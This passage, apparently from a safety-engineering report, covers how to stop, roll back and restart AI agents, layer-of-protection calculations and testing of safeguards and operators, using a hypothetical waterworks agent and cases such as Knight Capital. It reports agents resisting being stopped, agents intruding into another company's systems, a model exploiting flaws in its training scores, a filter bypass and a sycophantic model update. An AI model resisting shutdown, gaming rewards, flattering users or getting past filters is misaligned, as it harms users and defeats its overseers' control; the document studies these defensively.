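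Boeing relied on the pilots to correct such a failure. The US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) contrasts the federal assumption that pilots respond within four seconds with a Boeing simulator test in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would trigger. Real crews faced several alarms at once, and before the first crash their manuals did not explain MCAS.

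A third crew did save its aircraft. On the day before the first crash, different pilots flew the same plane with the same fault, switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface, and landed safely. So one crew in three succeeded. If crews failed only once in ten such emergencies, the chance of at least two failures in three would be

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.03

Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they suggest that even the conventional rate of one in ten is optimistic for this emergency. Boeing later made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act, so less depended on the pilots.

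The crashes also show why taking over is harder than stopping. Once the reactor's feed valve is closed, the operator has time to think, but a pilot who disconnects a faulty function still has to fly. Herrmann argues that people need to know why the automation is failing before they intervene. The driver of a self-parking car, for instance, should know whether a camera is dirty or whether the car was never able to recognise the obstacle. An assurance case that relies on a takeover therefore needs evidence that the operator can diagnose the failure and do the manual work that follows, not just press a button in time.

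### What people can do that designers did not plan

In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three of the aircraft's redundant hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces, and no procedure existed for that situation. With help from an instructor who happened to be a passenger, they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed on the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

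People can also respond to a threat before they understand it. Perez recounts how Hugging Face's security team and software agents stopped OpenAI's agents from intruding further into its computers in July 2026 without knowing where the intrusion came from. Human-centred AI research generally assumes that people make better decisions than AI systems when a situation is ambiguous or information is missing. Herrmann adopts this assumption but does not test it.

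These cases support keeping capable people involved, with working controls and some information that does not pass through the AI system, but they give an assessor little basis for crediting operators with similar rescues in future. The US investigators wrote that the DC-10 crew had far exceeded reasonable expectations, and an assessor can count only on performance that can reasonably be expected. People also remember successful rescues, while nobody records most of the occasions when an operator could have improvised and did not.

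### Making a stop procedure reliable

The first step in improving a stop procedure is to give operators the authority to use it. If they have to ask before they stop the reactor, the call takes time and the supervisor may refuse. A better rule lets them stop first and explain later, and management has to honour it even after a false alarm. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published AI developer safety frameworks they studied describe a power to pause or restrict a deployment without naming anyone who holds it, although they do name someone who can expand a deployment. The companies may have unpublished internal rules, but an outside assessor cannot give credit for those.

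Stopping should also cause little disruption. If the reactor has a button that pauses the feed for five minutes without ruining the batch, operators can use it while they are still unsure. Herrmann similarly recommends interventions that people can start quickly and reverse, and that end by themselves so that nobody has to remember to restore normal operation. Toyota applies the idea to its assembly lines, where a worker who pulls the cord first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two cannot fix the problem in time.

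Operators also need a clear trigger. An operator told to "stop the feed if the situation seems unsafe" must diagnose the problem under pressure, while one told to "press stop whenever the red temperature alarm sounds" has little to decide. For alarms that count as safety systems, industry guidance cited by HSE calls for a simple written response that is always the same. Such alarms should be easy to distinguish from others, have the highest priority and stay visible while active. The plant should also state and verify the workload it expects of the operator.

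At the reactor, the clear trigger might cut diagnosis and decision from 4 minutes to 1, and a distinctive alarm at the desk might cut noticing from 3 minutes to 1. The total then falls from 12 minutes to

2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7

The response now takes 7 of the 10 available minutes, but only if someone is always at the desk. An automatic switch that tripped at the alarm limit would take about 4 minutes because it skips the human steps. The switch is therefore the better main safeguard, with the button as a backup. Machinery law also treats emergency stops as a backup.

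Training has to include realistic failures, and the plant has to measure the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with tests of what people do. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has told the operator about automation bias, while a test can show whether the operator notices a wrong output and intervenes. Such tests are expensive, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

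The reactor's owner could test operators in a simulator by inserting wrong feed rates at unannounced times and recording how long each operator takes to press stop. If operators respond in time in 27 of 30 trials, the best estimate of the failure rate is one in ten, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in four. Even a good result applies only to hazards that the button can stop. Closing one valve stops the reactor's feed, but software running in several places may continue after someone stops one copy.

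## Stopping and rolling back models and agents

Suppose the waterworks also uses an AI agent to order chemicals, pay invoices, book repair crews and text customers. At nine one morning, the agent misreads a laboratory report as a sign of dangerous bacteria. By ten past nine, it has told 3,000 households to boil their water, ordered ten times the usual amount of chlorine and booked a crew to flush the pipes at noon. An operator notices the mistake and wants to stop the agent, but no physical control, such as a valve, will do that.

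An agent usually consists mainly of a model, often running on its provider's computers, that writes instructions such as "send this text to these numbers", and an ordinary program on another computer that carries them out. Perez stresses that the model's output has no effect until the program acts on it. When stopping the agent at ten past nine, the operator therefore has to prevent new actions, cancel the noon booking before the crew arrives, and do something about 3,000 messages that customers have already read.

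### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. He calls the list schematic, and it is not a shutdown sequence.

| Site | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No further output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | Model provider |
| Tool interfaces | The program loses access to a tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool | Deployer |
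| The program's server | The program stops | The model, and the possibility of restarting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with requests to its tools already sent | Model provider |
| Processors | The model cannot run on those chips | Copies on chips that others control | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment on that supply stops | Equipment elsewhere, and all effects outside | Utility or data centre |

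For the waterworks, the tool interfaces are probably the best place to start. The program needs credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys, for the text-message service, the supplier's ordering page and the bank. If the operator revokes them all, the agent can't use those services, whatever the model writes. If the operator revokes only the one for text messages, the agent may send the same false warning by email. The works therefore needs a complete list of the agent's credentials before anything goes wrong. Staff also need their own accounts so that they can still cancel the chlorine order after the agent's credentials are revoked.

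A reasonable order would be to revoke the credentials, copy the logs, shut down the program's server and then ask the model provider to block the account. Perez warns that cutting the power first can corrupt the logs, which the works needs to find out who received the message. A sudden stop can also interrupt a task halfway. If the agent has cancelled one chlorine delivery and not yet ordered its replacement, the works is left with no delivery. This agent is in a safe state when it takes no new actions, its records are intact, and a person has a list of its unfinished tasks.

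Redundancy can keep a program running after someone tries to stop it. Suppose the works' program has a second provider's model as an automatic backup. When the first provider blocks the account, the program switches to the backup and continues texting. The backup is designed to do this, so the stop plan has to cover every backup. Some models also have no provider who could switch them off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting risks as spreading irreversibly.

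Few processor-level controls are available yet. Export controls govern who may acquire chips, but not what the chips do afterwards. Perez describes proposals for processors that run only while someone periodically renews their authorisation. Like the watchdog, they would stop when an expected signal is missing. The works could apply this principle more simply by giving the agent credentials that expire every hour unless a separate system renews them. That system needs sound criteria for refusing renewal, because it will never stop the agent if it always renews the credentials.

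Some agents have acted against attempts to stop them, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent can also obey too readily. Perez describes a case in which a stranger posed as an agent's owner and got it to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative rights. He concludes that something outside the agent should check who issued a stop command and whether that person may give it. Without this check, an attacker could use a stop command to take over the agent.

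### When the source is unknown

All six sites assume somebody knows which agent to halt. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, did not know which agents to halt when its defences stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to Perez, about 700 of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test took part, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to them four days later.

The successful stop therefore took place at the target, which is not one of the six sites. Perez adds another site missing from his list, the channel the agents used to communicate with each other. Defences at the target have a large advantage because they do not require anyone to identify the agent, contact its owner or settle who may legally order a stop. But they protect only that target, so agents that Hugging Face had shut out could in principle have turned to another company while their source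 was still unknown.

This case suggests that the ordering page of the waterworks' supplier should not accept an order for ten times the usual amount until a person confirms it, whether a person or an agent placed it. That check would still work if the agent's own controls had failed, and it would also catch a clerk's typing error.

### What remains after a stop

Completed actions remain after a halt at any of the six sites. How many there are depends on the agent's speed and on the delay:

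completed actions = actions per second × seconds until the stop takes effect

The agent sent five texts a second, so it reached 3,000 households in ten minutes. If revoking its credentials takes two more minutes, another 600 households receive the message. People take minutes to respond at best, so a rate limit or an automatic cutoff helps more with a fast agent. Cutting off the text service automatically after 100 messages would have stopped the texts within 20 seconds.

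Another remedy is to delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. Perez suggests holding payments before they settle, keeping deleted files recoverable for a time, or delaying messages. With a 15-minute hold on mass texts, the operator who noticed the error at ten past nine could have cancelled them all. But if the bacteria are real, customers would drink the water for another 15 minutes. Perez therefore wants exceptions where delay is dangerous. For example, the works could let a duty manager release a genuine warning at once.

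Although software imposes the hold, it counts as an operator procedure, because the message goes out at the end unless a person cancels it.

### Four kinds of rollback

A stop prevents further errors, while a rollback returns something to an earlier state. A company that says it can roll back may mean any of four operations, and it may be able to do one of them well but not the others.

| Kind of rollback | What it restores | What it leaves or loses |
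|---|---|---|
| Model version | The earlier model | Everything the newer model has already written, ordered or recorded |
| Configuration | Earlier prompts, limits, permissions and switches | A model and data that may no longer match the old settings |
| Stored data | Records as they stood at an earlier time | Correct entries made since then |
| Effects in the world | Nothing directly, since staff can only cancel, refund or correct | Whatever people did in the meantime |

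Restoring a model version can be the easiest of the four if the old version is still loaded. Developers can also roll back a model during training, before customers use it. Perez notes that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in February 2026, after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored it.

Rolling back data is harder. Suppose a factory backs up its stock records at midnight, its AI agent starts entering wrong figures at nine, and someone notices at two in the afternoon. Staff have made about 40 correct entries an hour since seven, so restoring the midnight backup would remove roughly 280 correct entries along with the agent's errors. If a log records who made each entry, engineers can reverse only the agent's entries. Even then, a clerk may have cancelled a delivery because of a false stock figure, and the log would record the cancellation as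 an ordinary human decision. The agent must also have no access to the backup. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and regularly testing that staff can restore them.

Effects in the world can rarely be reversed, so operators can usually only compensate for them. The waterworks can cancel the chlorine order for a fee and text the 3,000 households that their water is safe. But it can't restore a café's lost morning of trade, and some customers may ignore the next warning even if it is real. An assessor should therefore not count a rollback as protection against harm that is complete before the rollback starts.

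### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital built up positions in 45 minutes that eventually cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the account of the SEC, the US stock market regulator, as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. No AI was involved, but the case shows in detail how removing a new version of software can spread a fault.

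Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For a new trading programme, Knight wrote code that reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The same flag had activated a function named Power Peg years earlier. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

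From July 27, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time. One technician missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme opened on August 1, seven servers correctly handled the orders that arrived with the flag, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that the customers already had their shares.

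Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so flagged orders now activated it there too. In total, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

The old code had been harmless as long as no order carried the flag. The staff rolled back the code while flagged orders kept coming in, a combination that had never worked. A known-good version is therefore reliable only with the settings and inputs it was proven on. Similarly, if a new analyser at the waterworks reported chlorine in micrograms instead of milligrams, last year's dosing model, once restored, would receive readings 1,000 times too high.

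Disconnecting the router would have been safer than repairing it live. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build one. Stopping the router would still have left Knight with the positions it had built up by then. By the end, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

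### The procedure, step by step

A rollback plan needs a working version to return to, so the operator should keep the earlier model together with its prompts, limits and data formats, and test the whole set on current inputs after every major change. If an update fixed a security flaw, restoring the earlier version brings the flaw back, and a rule-based controller or a clerk may be a better fallback.

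The next step is to release each new version to a small share of users first. If a fault affects a fraction q of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 requests. If the agent's supplier handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, reaching that number takes three days. Sending 10% shortens this to about seven hours, but each hour of delay in responding then affects ten times as many requests. The calculation assumes that someone or something recognises the fault when it appears. Knight released its code in stages, but the trading programme opened only after the last stage, so the staged release could not show how the code handled the programme's orders.

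The plan also needs a measurable trigger, such as "restore the old version if more than 2% of orders in an hour exceed twice the usual amount". Staff can easily miss signals that nobody has defined as triggers. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled" in the 90 minutes before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later that morning, senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that did not show the limits. An agent may also drift off course through steps that each look reasonable, so a trigger for drift has to measure many steps together. Perez cites one study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps in advance, but relying on a single study would be risky.

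User ratings can be a misleading trigger for rolling back a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollback began on April 28. People had to judge that the behaviour was harmful, because nothing had crashed and some users may have enjoyed the flattery, so a trigger based on crashes or ratings might never have tripped.

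The plan should name a person with the authority to decide, and a deputy, for every shift. It should also separate the decision to stop the agent from the decision to restore the old version, because they need different knowledge. The operator on duty can revoke the agent's credentials as soon as the trigger is met. An engineer should judge whether the old version is safe to run now, and can take an hour to do so once the agent has stopped.

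A rollback is complete only when it has reached every endpoint, meaning every server or device that runs the system. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes an April 29 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the rollback had reached all free users but not yet all paying ones. Some people could therefore still use the faulty version on the fourth day after its release, in a service with 500 million weekly users. Returning to the old model also did not undo the effects of advice that users had already followed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions, which address future conversations.

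Microsoft (2022) requires its teams to document how long it takes to complete a rollback across all endpoints and how long it takes to turn off a feature. Perez objects that such rules assume the ability to stop exists without requiring anyone to build it. He is right about the rollback plan, which teams only have to describe. But Microsoft also tells them to build a fallback for any predictable harmful failure they cannot prevent by design. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* mentions an updated standard that also covers agents.

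The slowest endpoint determines the result, and missing one is easy. If a technician overlooks each server with probability 0.01, the chance of overlooking at least one of eight is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08

With 400 devices, the chance of missing at least one is about 98%. The SEC believes that a simple double-check could have found the server Knight missed. If a second technician independently caught nine out of ten omissions, the chance of missing at least one would fall to about 0.8% for eight servers. For 400 devices it would still be about a third, so a program should compare the version on every device with the intended one. A rule should prevent devices that are switched off during the rollback from starting until they have the right version.

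### Which steps can run automatically

Software can do much of this work, including keeping old versions, limiting the first release, monitoring the trigger, revoking credentials and checking every endpoint. But the whole procedure counts as automatic only if no step between the trigger and the safe state waits for a person.

The class can again differ by hazard. Software that restores the old version when orders are unusually large is an automatic safeguard against large orders, but it is an operator procedure against flattery if a person has to notice the flattery and start the rollback. Compensation usually needs people too. If customers keep boiling clean water until someone writes a correction, the correction belongs on its own line in the inventory.

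Automatic restoration is also risky. Software that removed the new code from Knight's servers as soon as trading looked abnormal would have spread Power Peg faster than the staff did. Automatic restoration could also alternate between two bad versions. Automating the halt first is therefore safer, as is automating restoration only for versions that engineers have recently tested in current conditions. Where a halt is dangerous, as with the chlorine dosing, the fallback must also start automatically, so it needs those tests even more.

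### Conditions for resuming

Restarting is a separate decision from stopping, and Perez finds that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover it. The clearest recent example of a structured return to service followed the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. After learning of a way around the filters, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals.

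Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An operator can cut off only some users or functions if it has the information to tell them apart. If the works may have to stop the agent's payments but keep its chlorine orders, it should give the two functions different credentials now. Operators may also have to act quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

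Restoring access took longer. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the known bypass, and the government validated it. Access then returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic disputed that the stop had been necessary, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. The order is unpublished, so Perez's account is based largely on Anthropic's statements and press reports. The condition for resuming was limited, because blocking one demonstrated bypass removes the reason for the stop but gives little evidence about bypasses that nobody has demonstrated yet.

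For its office agent, the waterworks could write down the following conditions in advance:

- An engineer has replayed the laboratory report, and the agent now reads it correctly.
- Staff have dealt with every unfinished task and checked the records that the agent changed.
- The agent has new credentials, and the old ones no longer work.
- A named manager who did not make the repair has approved the restart.
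- For the first week, the agent only drafts its messages and orders, and a person sends them.

When operators restart a system, they also have to remove whatever was set up during the stop or test. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added the test data to its recovery checklist, but according to the SEC it did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

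## Adding up the safeguards and testing the total

The waterworks has six safeguards for its chlorine dosing, and its owner has to show how often the town could still receive dangerous water. That frequency can be estimated with a few multiplications using layer of protection analysis, in which an alarm response usually counts as a tenfold reduction in risk.

### How the method works

The analyst takes one hazard and one cause at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies this by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard that could stop the harm:

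frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

If a hazard has several causes, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results. The owner then compares the total with the frequency it has decided to tolerate.

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a worked example from a draft of the process industry's safety standard. High pressure in a reactor could burst a plastic column and start a fire. One cause is a loss of cooling water, which happens about once in ten years. The analysts assign a 0.1 chance of failure to each of four protections: control of ignition sources, a temperature control loop, an alarm with an operator, and restricted access to the area. They assign 0.01 to a relief valve. Together, these figures give one fire in 10 million years from this cause. The other cause, also about once in ten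 years, is a failure of the control loop itself. The loop can't then count as a protection, so this cause leads to a fire ten times as often and accounts for ten elevenths of the total.

The draft standard sets four main conditions for counting a safeguard as an independent layer:

- It is specific, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or limit this particular hazard.
- It is independent of the other layers.
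- It is dependable, so the owner can count on it to do its job despite random breakdowns and design mistakes.
- It is auditable, so staff can check regularly that it still works.

The draft also requires each layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, adds that a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer.

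The guidance also requires a layer to be independent of the cause. If a tank overflows because its gauge has failed, an alarm from the same gauge gets no credit. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists similar cases in which the British regulator refuses credit for an operator because the operator closes a valve that belongs to another layer, reads the same sensor as the control system, or has other work to do at the time.

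### The waterworks calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose about once a year the model runs normally but commands a dose of chlorine that would make people ill. The owner will accept overdosed water reaching houses at most once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year.

A fixed cap on the dose would let through a large overdose on an ordinary day, so the controller now adjusts the limit according to the chlorine level measured at the outlet. The works has also built a holding tank after the outlet analyser, which gives the operator thirty minutes instead of six to respond before the water reaches the first houses.

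| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand | Why it counts or does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | 0.01 | Blocks the excessive dose |
| Trip valve | 0.01 | Closes the chlorine line and stops the outlet pumps |
| Alarm, operator and stop button | 0.1 | The operator can stop the pumps within thirty minutes |
| Hardware watchdog | Not counted | The model is still sending its regular signal |
| Standby controller | Not counted | It needs the same operator to turn the key |
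| Rollback | Not counted | An engineer finds the fault in the records, probably hours later |

The watchdog would count in a separate calculation for a hung computer. Rollback can prevent the next dangerous command, so it should be counted as reducing the frequency of the cause. The 0.1 for the operator is the conventional figure for responding to an alarm, but with only six minutes to respond, the operator would get no credit.

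Multiplying the figures for the three safeguards gives

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year

That is one overdose in 100,000 years, ten times better than the owner requires.

### Three safeguards with one analyser

The calculation is wrong because all three safeguards rely on the outlet analyser. If the analyser reads too low, the dose limit stays too high, the trip valve stays open and the alarm stays silent.

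Suppose the analyser develops this fault about once in 100 years and the works tests it once a year. On average, the probability that it has already failed silently is 0.005. The 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1 cover everything except the analyser, so the analyst has to consider both of its possible states:

- Analyser failed: 0.005 × 1 = 0.005
- Analyser working: 0.995 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about 0.005 overdoses a year, or one every 200 years. This is 500 times the first result and 50 times the tolerable frequency. Better valves or more training would hardly change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the analyser.

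The works could give the trip valve its own analyser. The dose limit and the operator still share the first one, so they both fail with probability

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0060

The trip valve fails if its analyser has failed or if the rest of the trip fails:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0150

If the two analysers fail independently, all three safeguards fail with probability

0.0060 × 0.0150 ≈ 0.00009

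With one dangerous command a year, this is just below the limit of 0.0001. But it depends on the operator. Without that credit, the dose limit fails as often as the trip valve, and the result is

0.0150 × 0.0150 ≈ 0.00022

This is more than twice the limit. Even perfect analysers would only lower it to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which leaves no margin.

The two analysers may also fail together, for example if the same deposit builds up on both. Suppose a tenth of analyser failures are shared, as in the beta-factor model. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.0005, and each analyser fails separately with probability 0.0045:

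0.0005 + (0.0045 + 0.001) × (0.0045 + 0.01) ≈ 0.00058

The works fails its own test again, by a factor of nearly six. To pass, it would have to show that no more than about 1 in 500 analyser failures is shared, which would be very hard. Testing both analysers every month is more practical, since it lowers each one's probability of silent failure to about 0.0004 and the total to about 0.00006. However, the tests have to reveal shared faults. A test can also cause a shared fault if the technician calibrates both analysers with the same mislabelled chlorine solution.

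| Arrangement | Overdoses reaching houses per year | Below 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, wrongly treated as independent | 0.00001 | Yes |
| One analyser for all three | 0.005 | No |
| Second, independent analyser for the trip valve | 0.00009 | Barely |
| The same, without credit for the operator | 0.00022 | No |
| Two analysers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00058 | No |
| The same, with monthly tests | 0.00006 | Yes |

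These results also assume that the model reads a different chlorine sensor. If it reads the first outlet analyser, a low reading can cause the overdose as well as disabling the dose limit and the alarm. The analyser fails this way once in 100 years, and then only the trip valve is left:

0.01 × 0.015 = 0.00015 a year

This cause alone would exceed the limit, even with a second analyser for the trip valve.

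### How precise the result is

AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* describes the basic method as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A result of 0.00009 is therefore too close to the limit of 0.0001 to tell whether the true value is below it. If the model gave six dangerous commands rather than five in five years, the total would exceed the limit.

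The frequency of dangerous commands is probably the least certain number in the example. If the works has run the model for one year and seen one such command, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from once in 40 years to nearly six times a year. It may also change whenever someone retrains the model. Replaying recorded days through the model can narrow the range if the records include enough unusual weather.

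Published failure figures don't resolve the question either. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, gives a typical failure figure of 0.01 for a control loop, while the draft standard gives 0.1. Wen counts conventional automatic controls as AI, so neither figure is much use for estimating how often a learned model fails. The draft gives 0.01 for a trained person without stress and between 0.5 and 1 for one under stress. An analyst who chose the favourable figure for each safeguard could easily make an inadequate plant pass. According to Chambers, some analyses combine optimistic and pessimistic assumptions that happen to cancel out, which the regulator does not accept.

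If safeguards depend on one another in many ways, analysts can use a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of failures that leads to the harm. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees where analysts cannot ignore dependence, but notes that they require specialised tools and expertise. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) keeps the simpler method for most layers. It treats the control system and the safety system differently, using the probability that both fail together, through a physical fault or a security failure, instead of the product of their separate failure probabilities. The waterworks calculation handles its shared analyser in much the same way.

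All these methods need a countable cause. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for their study of AI coding agents because people can lose control of such agents gradually, without any single event starting it. The waterworks can count dangerous doses, but it would struggle to count the times its staff trusted the office agent slightly too much, so multiplication is a poor way to assess the risk of misplaced trust.

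### Testing the automatic safeguards

The calculation is only as good as the evidence for its figures, and that evidence differs between automatic safeguards and operator procedures.

| | Automatic safeguards | Operator procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Fault injection, forced switchover, periodic proof tests | Unannounced timed drills, rollback rehearsals |
| Supporting records | Calibration, repairs, past trips | Staffing, training, past responses |
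| Cost of one more test | Almost nothing for software, more for a valve | The time of operators and observers |
| What makes old results unreliable | Wear, new parts, software updates | New staff, fading skills, new screens, and changes to the equipment they use |

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, explains that engineers do this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. At the waterworks, engineers could disconnect the pump, feed the controller a command for ten times the normal dose, and check that it applies the limit. They could then repeat the test with a frozen analyser, a missing reading or a restarting controller.

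A forced switchover, in which engineers disable the main computer to see whether the spare takes over, is also fault injection. It supports the claim that the water supply will keep running, but does not count as evidence of protection against an overdose.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that injects faults into the messages between AI agents, the calls to the model and the calls to outside tools. The software records normal and disturbed runs in the same format, but users have to compare the records themselves. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents under simulated production failures and also measures how consistent and robust they are.

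The injected faults should resemble real ones. An agent that survives 1,000 lost connections may still fail when a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It also varies whether a fault is permanent, temporary or intermittent. No comparable collection exists for water-dosing models, so the works would have to start with its own incident log and those of its supplier's other customers.

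### What fault injection found in one agent system

Suppose the waterworks' office agent orders chlorine and the supplier's confirmation gets lost. The works may receive two deliveries if the agent tries again, or none if it assumes the first order went through. One remedy is to give each order a number, so that the supplier's computer ignores a second order with the same number. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

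Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the limits of this remedy. He built a system that carries out an agent's actions and injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost responses and tampered records. A separate record at the target tracked what happened. In 200 crash and replay trials, the three simpler versions of the system each repeated an action 117 times, while the full version never did.

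Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the system checks with the target after a crash to see whether the action took place. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials of one kind of crash it could not determine whether its action had gone through. In the waterworks example, the supplier would deliver the chlorine once, but the agent could not determine whether it was coming, and a test that counted only duplicate orders would miss this problem.

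The full version handled actions at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unfinished, because it does not mark an action as complete without that evidence. This is reasonable for payments but a poor choice for an urgent warning to customers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the same researcher built the system, the target and the tests, so the results apply to this design and not to agents in general.

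### Proof tests and what they miss

A proof test checks whether a safeguard that rarely acts would still work. For the trip valve, a technician feeds water with a known high chlorine level into the analyser and checks that the valve closes fully within the required time.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* warns that the usual reliability calculation assumes the test reveals every dangerous fault, but real tests often don't. Some parts cannot survive a test, some tests would expose workers to danger, and others can't run while the plant is operating. In other cases the method doesn't cover every fault. For example, holding the analyser's sensor in a beaker of test solution will not reveal a blocked pipe between the water main and the sensor.

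Suppose the yearly test reveals nine out of ten dangerous faults in the analyser, and the others remain until the works replaces it after ten years. The average probability that the analyser has failed is then

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × (0.01 × 10 / 2) = 0.0045 + 0.005 = 0.0095

This is nearly double the 0.005 in the example. If two such analysers have independent failures, the total rises from 0.00009 to about 0.0002, twice the limit. A better test would sample water from the main, so that the test covers the pipe too.

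### Testing people

In a waterworks drill, an engineer makes the outlet analyser show a high reading at a time the operator doesn't expect, and records when the operator presses the stop button. Staff may want to disconnect the button from the pumps during the drill to keep the water flowing. Someone else must then be ready to stop the pumps in a real emergency, and must reconnect the button afterwards.

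*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* asks for training records, emergency exercises and a test of people that resembles the functional test of a machine. Training records alone are weak evidence, and staffing records can be more revealing. If the desk is empty 5% of the time and an operator at the desk fails once in ten demands, the probability of failure is

1 − (0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.145

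The safeguard's 0.1 is then no longer justified, although someone was at the desk for every drill. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* describes a method for checking whether a site has enough people to deal with a hazardous incident. It treats such incidents as the worst case for staffing because workload and stress are high and people depend on communication.

Published methods for AI oversight are less developed. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), whether a person catches an AI system's error depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the person is, and how well the available interventions work. A drill can vary each of these. For example, the works could insert an obvious tenfold overdose in one drill and a slow drift in another, or make the first stop command fail and see whether the operator tries something else.

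Buscemi and colleagues include fault injection among their robustness checks, but all seven of their human oversight checks review arrangements, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. A company could pass those seven without running a timed drill. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using experiments where a checklist gives an unclear answer. They leave open how often to repeat the experiments, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

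Most research on human oversight is of limited help with such questions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), it consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to examine what people do in real workplaces. The works therefore needs results from its own operators, not a success rate from a laboratory study.

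A rollback rehearsal tests people and software together. An engineer restores the previous dosing model at a quiet hour, with the old rule-based controller controlling the pump, and times each step until every device runs the right version. The rehearsal also has to include the decision to roll back, which may be the slowest step. If a manager approved the rollback the day before, the measured time leaves that step out.

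### How many tests are enough

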